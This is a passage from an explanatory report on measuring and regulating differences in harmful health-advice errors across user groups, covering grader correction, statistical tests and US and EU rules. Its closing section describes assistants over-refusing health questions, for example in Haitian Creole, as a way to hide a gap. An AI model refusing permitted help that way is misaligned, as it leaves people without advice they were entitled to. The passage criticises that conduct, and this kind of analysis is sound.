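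For a visible rate of 4.34%, this gives (0.0434 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula for automated grading and adds a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty about both the grader and the answers.

The correction backfires if the grader's accuracy differs between groups and the analyst uses one set of figures for both. In the example with specificities of 98% and 97%, using 98% for both groups would increase the false gap from about 1 point to 1.3, because the formula divides it by 0.78. With a poor grader, the divisor could be 0.3, which would more than triple the false gap. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem when comparing two models on biology questions. One grader's divisor was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09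 for the other's, and a shared correction produced a confident result in the wrong direction. The same algebra applies to groups of users.

There is good evidence that graders treat groups differently. In *HealMed*, medical experts scored the Japanese answers 0.84 points higher than the Thai ones, but the grader scored them only 0.08 points higher, because it was stricter than the experts in Japanese but not in Thai. The samples were small, and some of the 0.84-point gap could reflect differences between the experts. But graders' accuracy also depended on language in other tests. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), graders were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that compared the grader with people only in English, or not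 at all.

A grader can also judge some assistants' answers more harshly than others'. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), two models graded the same medical answers for unsafe overconfidence. In a sample that physicians also checked, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but its specificity was only 55%, compared with 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4-nano also flagged 54 percentage points more of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers than Sonnet did, but only 5 points more of Grok 4.3's. If poorer users mostly had one of these two assistants and richer users the other, such a grader could create a large false gap by income.

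The type of error also affects how easily a gap can be found. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found that graders detect some clinical errors better than others, and omissions seem to be especially hard. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders could tell incomplete answers to patients from complete ones. Given one of each, the graders would rank them correctly 49% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Suppose two groups both get false statements in 1% of answers, but omissions occur in 1% of one group's answers and 2% of the other's. A grader that catches 90% of false statements and 40% of omissions would shrink that one-point gap to 0.4 points, even if it never flagged a good answer. People who get less complete answers because of how they write could therefore look almost as well served as everyone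 else.

Clinicians therefore have to check the grader separately in each group against the same standard, because measured agreement depends heavily on the standard used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

These checks take many clinician readings because the formula requires a very precise figure for specificity. If clinicians check 1,000 acceptable answers and the grader passes 98% of them, the true specificity could be about 0.9 points higher or lower. This alone makes the corrected error rate uncertain by about 1.1 points in either direction. Distinguishing a 3% error rate from a 2% one this way would take roughly 6,000 clinician readings of randomly chosen answers per group, more than the 3,800 needed if clinicians did all the grading.

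Having clinicians read samples of both the flagged and the unflagged answers, as in the monitoring design above, is much more efficient. If the grader sorts a very large number of answers, clinicians need to read only about 1,240 per group (270 flagged and 970 unflagged), a third of the original number. This method also doesn't require the grader to be equally accurate in both groups. The total is approximate because clinicians would find only about four to six errors that the grader missed in each group's unflagged sample.

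### Many groups and repeated looks

An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if no group really differs and the tests are independent. An auditor who repeats all 20 tests every month on new conversations can expect about 12 false alarms a year. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of groups. With 20 groups, the number of conversations needed to detect a difference between 3% and 2% rises from 3,800 to about 7,300 per group.

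Tests repeated on a growing dataset also produce more false alarms. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, testing at the 5% level after each new batch of data raises the chance of a false alarm to 14% with five tests and 32% with fifty (about one a week for a year). Someone who never stops testing is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

Newer tests let auditors check the results as often as they like. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that there is no problem. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the total every day and raise the alarm if it reaches 20.

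In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) used a test of this kind on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a Bonferroni correction that delayed detection only slightly. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 to 80 reports, depending on how overrepresented a group had to be to count. That is far fewer than the thousands of conversations above, because the difference was so large.

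The method needs an assumption about how inclined each group is to report. If a group sends in 1.75 times its expected share of reports and is at most 25% more inclined to report than average, its true risk is at least 1.4 times the average. A group that isn't flagged may still have a high risk, because its members may be less inclined to report.

Gradual change can also be detected with a control chart, such as the common CUSUM chart. Each month, the chart subtracts a small allowance from the gap and adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. With an allowance of 0.3 points and a threshold of 1, monthly gaps of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 would trigger an alarm in the fourth month, even if no single month's gap was significant. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested such charts on simulated patients and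 found that false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which set of patients they had simulated than on the disease. A threshold that works for Spanish may therefore not work for Vietnamese, so an auditor should set each language's threshold from its own history.

### Borrowing data from other groups

Some groups will never have 3,800 conversations. A hierarchical model handles this by pulling each group's estimate toward the average, most strongly for small groups. The weight on a group's own result is the variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to chance in the group's result.

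For example, suppose that the average error rate is 2% and groups' true rates typically differ from it by about 0.5 percentage points. In a group with 300 graded conversations, clinicians find 12 harmful errors, or 4%. The model gives the group's own result a weight of about 28%, so its estimate is about 2.6%. With 10,000 conversations and the same 4% error rate, the weight would be 93% and the estimate about 3.9%.

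Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that multilevel models largely remove the need for corrections like Bonferroni because they already pull extreme results toward the middle. Fogliato and Akpinar (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, used a related method to estimate language models' accuracy on small sets of questions. Their estimates were consistently more precise than simple averages and had narrower confidence intervals.

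However, pooling works worst for the groups that most need attention. If the small group's true error rate is 4%, the pooled estimate of 2.6% hides most of the problem. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that, in simulated school test results, borrowing data from dissimilar groups made estimates for very small groups less accurate. The estimate for Haitian Creole should therefore borrow from other languages with little training data, not from a mostly English average. The model in *DEPART* (2026) could help, since it separates the part of an accuracy gap associated with a language from the part specific to one model or test. An auditor should also publish the group's own 4% estimate, with its wide interval, next to the pooled one.

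### Absolute and relative gaps

If 3% of answers to one group are harmful and 2% of answers to another are, the absolute gap is 1 percentage point and the relative gap is 1.5 times. The absolute gap means 100 more harmful answers in every 10,000. The relative gap shows how unequal the risk is, and it can be used directly in the earlier formula for burden per person, which multiplies the ratios at each step.

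The absolute gap and the ratio between two groups' error rates can move in opposite directions. If an update lowers the rates from 3% and 2% to 1.8% and 1%, both groups are safer and the absolute gap falls from 1 point to 0.8, but the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.8. A developer who said the gap had narrowed and a critic who said it had widened would both be right. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* warns that reporting only one of the measures can bias how people judge progress.

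The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts errors or good answers. Error rates of 3% and 2% differ by a factor of 1.5, but the corresponding shares of good answers, 97% and 98%, differ by only about 1%. Vaccination figures show the same effect. In *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality*, a comparison of 92 countries, regional inequality was greater in absolute terms for vaccination coverage than for the share of children with no doses, but smaller in relative terms. The paper also found that ratios were more sensitive to small numbers. For example, if one group gets three errors in 1,000 answers and another gets one, the ratio is three, but one more error in the second group would halve it.

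Grader mistakes affect the absolute gap and the ratio differently. If a grader misses 20% of errors in both groups but never flags a good answer, true error rates of 2% and 3% are measured as 1.6% and 2.4%. The absolute gap shrinks, but the ratio is still 1.5. False flags add nearly the same amount to both rates, so the absolute gap barely changes but the ratio moves toward 1. With the 98% specificity in the earlier example, a true ratio of 1.5 appears as 1.2. A monitor should therefore publish both groups' corrected rates, so that readers can calculate either measure.

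### What "no significant difference" means

When a test finds no significant difference, the groups may be alike, or the sample may be too small to tell. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, the number of diseases with a significant gap between groups correlated more strongly with the gap's size relative to the smallest gap the test could detect (rank correlation 0.78) than with its raw size (0.56). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found no significant difference, but its intervals were wide enough to allow a serious gap.

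A confidence interval shows how large a gap is consistent with the data. Suppose clinicians find 10 harmful errors in 500 conversations from one group and 12 in 500 from another, or 2.0% and 2.4%. The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +2.2 points, so the second group's error rate could be more than double the first's. With the same percentages in 20,000 conversations per group, the interval would run from 0.1 to 0.7 points. That difference is significant, yet the larger study is much more reassuring because it rules out a gap of more than 0.7 points.

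Equivalence testing turns this into a pass rule. The auditor first chooses the smallest gap that would matter, and the assistant passes only if the data rule out gaps that large in either direction. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual method, two one-sided tests, which amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within those limits. With a limit of 1 point, the assistant would pass in the study with 20,000 conversations per group but not in the one with 500.

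*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence testing for insurance prices because, under an ordinary significance test, a company with little data can pass simply because nobody can prove a gap, while one with a lot of data can fail over a trivial difference. Under equivalence testing, collecting more data helps a company whose gap is small. If two groups both have a true error rate of 2%, an 80% chance of passing takes about 3,400 conversations per group when the limit on the gap is 1 percentage point, and about 13,400 when it is half a point.

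For the smallest groups, the result depends mainly on whether the test presumes that a system is fair or unfair until proven otherwise. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls these the optimist's model and the pessimist's model. With 100 conversations in a rare language, an assistant would pass the optimist's test in almost any realistic case and fail the pessimist's even if it were perfect.

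An auditor can still report the highest error rate that the data allow for such a group. If clinicians find no harmful errors in *n* conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, a rule of thumb that *Missing data as data* explains. For 100 conversations, the auditor should report that the error rate is probably below 3%. If the rate for everyone else is 2%, with little uncertainty, the data rule out a gap of more than about 1 percentage point against the group.

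## Who has to look for gaps, and what should follow when one is found

Monitoring on this scale is expensive, and the results may embarrass the developer. As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor the EU's laws on AI and medical devices require anyone to compare how often a general assistant used at home makes harmful errors for different groups. Existing duties fall mostly on hospitals, insurers and medical device makers.

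### What American hospitals have to check

The closest American rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The current regulation, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), covers "patient care decision support tools", which are any tools, from flowcharts to AI systems, that a covered entity uses to support clinical decisions. Most covered entities are hospitals, clinics and insurers with funding from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Covered entities must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the protected traits, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination (AGORA, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). HHS confirms in a letter that the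 rule doesn't prescribe particular steps.

Covered entities have had to comply since May 1, 2025. A federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity that October, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force. The American College of Radiology called HHS's intentions for enforcing it "less clear" after the department reorganized and removed several compliance resources from its website.

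This rule almost certainly doesn't apply when someone at home asks ChatGPT about a rash. A developer without HHS funding isn't a covered entity, and selling software to the government under an ordinary procurement contract doesn't make it one. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* adds that the rule covers only tools that affect patient care within the covered entity's own programs. If a hospital put the same model on its website for patients, the hospital's general duty not to discriminate would apply.

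Even in a hospital, the rule fits assistants badly. The duty to identify risky tools applies only to those with inputs that measure a protected trait, such as a kidney formula with a box for race. An assistant takes free text, so a hospital could reasonably conclude that it has no such input, even though its answers may be worse when questions are written in poorer English. The list of protected traits includes limited English, as part of national origin, but not low health literacy or lack of insurance.

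The regulation is stricter about translation. A covered entity must have a qualified human translator review any machine translation of text that is critical to a patient's rights or care, text where accuracy is essential, or complex or technical documents. Discharge instructions would normally qualify. But hospitals often hand over the instructions in English, and if the patient's daughter then pastes them into an assistant, nobody has to review the translation. Errors are therefore most likely to go unchecked when the hospital has already failed to provide a translation.

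The best-known state laws don't fill the gap. California requires clinics to label messages to patients about clinical matters if generative AI wrote them and no clinician reviewed them. It also bans AI products from implying that they are licensed clinicians. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. That law concerned decisions such as whether someone gets health care, rather than answers to questions.

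### When an assistant counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could require much more, but only of medical devices. Whether software is a device depends mainly on its intended use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that software for a healthy lifestyle, unrelated to any disease, is not legally a device. If the software links a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases, the FDA may treat it as a device but chooses not to enforce the device rules. A separate exemption covers some software that supports clinical decisions, but only when the user is a health professional.

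The FDA revised its guidance on both categories on January 6, 2026. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* describes the changes as a relaxation, and Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) notes that the revised guidance does not provide a comprehensive AI policy.

A general assistant therefore stays outside device law mostly because its developer says that it isn't for diagnosis or treatment. Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that this isn't enough to exempt ChatGPT Health. Regulators can also infer intended use from a product's design and from what the company knows about how customers use it, and the article predicts that people will use ChatGPT Health to avoid seeing a doctor about a lingering cough. The argument is strong on the facts, since OpenAI itself publishes figures on health questions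 asked outside clinic hours. But if the FDA accepted it, OpenAI would have to seek clearance for an enormous range of uses or stop answering many questions. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) defends light regulation partly because people want access to diagnostics without going through the medical system.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that gives more weight to differences between groups than any rule now in force. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a firm that sells regulatory services, the paper proposes ten kinds of test, including one that compares performance across demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels. It would rate advice about whether to go to the emergency room for chest pain as high-risk, even though the advice is only information, and adding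 "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the rating.

None of this is binding yet. On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for these ideas. Comments closed on October 19. In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments and had not yet issued a policy. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the agency not to apply the word "device" to tools outside the statutory definition. If the FDA agrees, and general assistants stay outside that definition, even a strict final policy on literacy and dialect would not cover the products most people use.

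### European rules

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Providers must examine the data for these systems for biases that could affect health and safety and, where appropriate, state how the system performs for specific groups. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, delayed these duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

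A provider's duties also depend on the assistant's intended purpose. Anil and colleagues conclude that an assistant intended to inform diagnosis or treatment probably counts as medical device software, while one for general health information may fall outside device law and face only data-protection and consumer rules. European device law usually requires an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and that requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. A general assistant whose provider disclaims medical use would avoid both the device-law duties and the AI Act's high-risk duties.

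The duties could also shrink for devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the Commission to specify by August 2, 2027 where existing product laws give equal protection, so that it can limit the matching AI Act requirements. The Commission must also publish guidance by September 2027 on monitoring high-risk systems in use. That guidance would be a good place to recommend reporting results by group.

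One new provision, Article 4a, does cover general assistants. It allows developers of any AI system to process specially protected data, such as health or ethnicity data, to detect and correct bias. The processing must be "strictly necessary". Lawmakers reinstated that test after the Commission proposed a looser one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A developer must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't work. It must also limit access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias. By its terms, the article creates no obligation to look for bias in these systems.

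Article 4a also bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data, so it is a poor basis for having a university hold the group labels while the developer holds the error grades. The university would probably need users' explicit consent. A panel of volunteers could give it, but the millions of other users haven't.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Covers a general assistant at home? | Requires a comparison of errors by group? |
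|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 1557, decision support tools | In force; compliance since May 2025 | No | No, only reasonable efforts to find and reduce risk |
| US Section 1557, machine translation | In force | No | No, but requires human review of important text |
| FDA device policy | January 2026 guidance in use; no generative AI policy yet | Only if its intended use is medical | Under discussion |
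| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Start December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if intended for a high-risk use | Partly, through bias checks on data and reporting by group where appropriate |
| EU AI Act, Article 4a | In force since July 2026 | Yes | No, but permits the use of sensitive data |
| EU medical device law | In force | Only if its intended purpose is medical | No express duty |

### How drug safety works

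Drug companies in the United States have to send the FDA any report of a serious, unexpected side effect within 15 days. Doctors and patients can report too, but don't have to. Device makers and hospitals have similar duties for deaths and serious injuries. No similar rule covers general AI assistants. The case of the man who poisoned himself with bromide after consulting ChatGPT became known because the three doctors who treated him chose to write a journal article about it.

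Most drug side effects go unreported too, with a median of 94% missed across the 37 studies in Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review. A report usually depends on someone connecting the symptom to the drug, so side effects in people who rarely see a clinician are probably missed more often. The FDA also searches insurance claims and medical records for unreported side effects, but uninsured people leave few claims. Copying this system for AI assistants would therefore reproduce some of the blind spots that subgroup monitoring is supposed to remove.

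Developers do have one advantage over drug regulators. The FDA often has only a rough idea of how many people took a drug, whereas OpenAI can count health conversations by language. If hospitals reported 30 injuries among Vietnamese speakers and 300 among English speakers, the developer could divide each figure by that group's number of health conversations. Differences in reporting would still distort the comparison, but comparing the rates would be much better than comparing 30 with 300.

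A drug safety signal leads to an investigation, after which the FDA can change the label, require another study, restrict who may prescribe the drug or seek its withdrawal. The FDA had received many reports of impaired driving in people taking the sleeping pill zolpidem, but usually couldn't tell whether the drug was the cause. Then laboratory data showed that eight hours after a standard 10 mg dose, about 15% of women but only 3% of men still had enough of the drug in their blood to impair driving. In 2013, two decades after approving zolpidem, the agency kept it available to women but halved their recommended dose. Reports alone hadn't revealed the difference between the sexes, which suggests that AI assistants need planned comparisons, such as paired prompts, alongside any reporting system.

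### What developers have asked for

In *Keeping Patients First* (April 2026), OpenAI calls for "regulatory sandboxes", where clinics can try AI for a limited time under supervision, and says regulators should be able to suspend deployments that pose unacceptable risk. It asks the FDA to clarify which AI systems are not subject to device rules, and to let companies test broad systems on representative cases instead of disease by disease. It also supports a ban on AI posing as a licensed clinician.

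The document doesn't propose checking errors by user group. It does call for government AI pilots to report publicly on patients' costs, waiting times and health outcomes, which could be broken down by language or insurance. OpenAI already cites group figures on benefits, so it could probably report errors by group too. For example, it cites a study of more than 155,000 adults eligible for HIV prevention medication, in which 80% of those who used a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology came from racial and ethnic minority communities. People who engaged with the chatbot started the medication at three times the rate of those who didn't, though they may have been more interested in it to begin with.

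Some in the industry want fewer tests before release and more monitoring afterwards. According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering this approach, and the firm strongly favors it because a study before launch covers only one version of a product. That is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for cutting earlier tests. Suppose an assistant gives one language group 100,000 health answers a week, with harmful errors in 3% of them instead of 2%. The group would receive 1,000 additional harmful answers every week that the difference went unnoticed. Paired prompts could reveal some of these gaps before anyone got hurt.

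### Who could do the monitoring

Developers are in the best position to measure errors because they have the conversations, know which model produced each answer, and can fix what they find. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors told the FDA that the makers of these tools are best equipped to evaluate them. But developers also decide what to publish. OpenAI announced a fall in flagged errors without giving the starting rate, and a company that found a gap between groups would have even less reason to share the details.

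A regulator can make every company use the same definitions and publish bad results as well as good ones. In Europe, the AI Office now solely supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including ChatGPT, and Orrick notes that it can inspect companies and demand information. American regulators are further behind. Malek reports in *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the FDA asked for ideas on measuring that performance in September 2025. Over a year later, the agency has no generative AI policy. Users might fear a government archive of their health conversations, but a regulator could avoid creating one by collecting only totals.

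Hospitals and clinics see the injuries. A triage nurse could ask every patient whether they had consulted an AI first and what it had advised, and the hospital may already know the patient's language and insurance. If patients agreed to share the conversation, staff could see whether the advice was wrong. But hospitals never see people who stay home, and they don't know how many others asked the same question and were fine. They would also be checking another company's product without being paid for it.

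Independent researchers have no product to defend, and they have produced most of the public evidence on gaps between groups. But they depend on companies for access to real conversations, and a company can withdraw it. Researchers without access have to write their own questions, often for a programming interface that behaves differently from the app. As an example of what outsiders can add, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, draw on research into how people use chatbots for emotional support and argue that this use is hard to fit into the FDA's ideas of "intended use" and "postmarket performance".

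The most workable arrangement is probably for developers to measure errors by group, using a regulator's definitions, and for outside clinicians to regrade a random sample. Hospitals would also report serious injuries. The legal duty should depend on how many people use an assistant for health. If it depended on intended purpose, companies would be rewarded for disclaiming health use even when their own usage figures show it.

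### What to do about a gap

Some responses to a gap reduce the harm to a group, but others mainly reduce the help it gets. People with no other source of advice lose the most when an assistant is restricted, so each response should be compared with what they would do without the assistant.

Improving the answers for everyone is the safest place to start. An assistant could always include the dose, the warning signs and when to seek help, however the question is worded. Nobody loses access, and the developer doesn't need to guess who has low health literacy. The gap may remain if all groups improve equally, but that is a poor reason to withhold an improvement. The answers could become too long for people who read slowly, so a developer should test a fix on readers with low health literacy as well as against a checklist.

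Clarifying questions are more likely to narrow a gap that comes from incomplete messages. If follow-up questions completed half of the incomplete messages in the earlier invented example, the two groups' error rates would fall from 3% and 3.8% to 2% and 2.4%, halving the gap. But typing another reply is harder for someone with little English. If a tenth of the group with more errors gave up, 10 of every 100 people who asked would leave without an answer, and the group would receive only one or two fewer harmful answers per 100 people. The assistant can limit this loss by putting any emergency advice before its question and letting people answer by voice or with a tap.

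Sending people to a human works only if someone is there to help. If ChatGPT sent just 1% of the 40 million people who ask it about healthcare each day to a nurse for a ten-minute call, the calls would take about 67,000 hours a day, or about 11,000 nurses each spending six hours on the phone. Human help therefore has to be reserved for a small number of urgent or confusing cases, and it must be free and in the caller's language. Telling everyone to see a doctor is much cheaper for the developer, but it passes the cost to the user. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper would count sending everyone to the emergency room as a harm.

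Restricting a feature is sometimes right, for example when a translation tool makes harmful errors as often as Microsoft's did in Somali. Whether to restrict advice about emergencies depends on what people would do without it. In the earlier invented example, switching the assistant off would mean 32 fewer timely visits per 100 emergencies among people with poor access, compared with 5 fewer among people with good access. But if nine in ten of those with poor access would go to the emergency room on their own, they would be better off without the assistant. A developer that doesn't know which case applies should find out from the people affected before it removes anything, unless the errors are already causing serious injuries.

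A narrow restriction usually does less damage than a broad one. An assistant that confuses drug names in Haitian Creole could stop translating doses and instead show the original text and the number of a free interpreter line. It could still explain when chest pain needs an ambulance. The developer should retest the feature on a fixed date, since a temporary restriction on a language with few speakers could easily last for years if few customers complain.

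Restrictions can also hide a gap. If an assistant refused every health question in Haitian Creole, its rate of harmful answers in that language would be zero. Monitors should therefore count refusals and useless referrals as failures, in the same table as the errors. The FDA's paper would treat excessive refusal by a device as a failed test.
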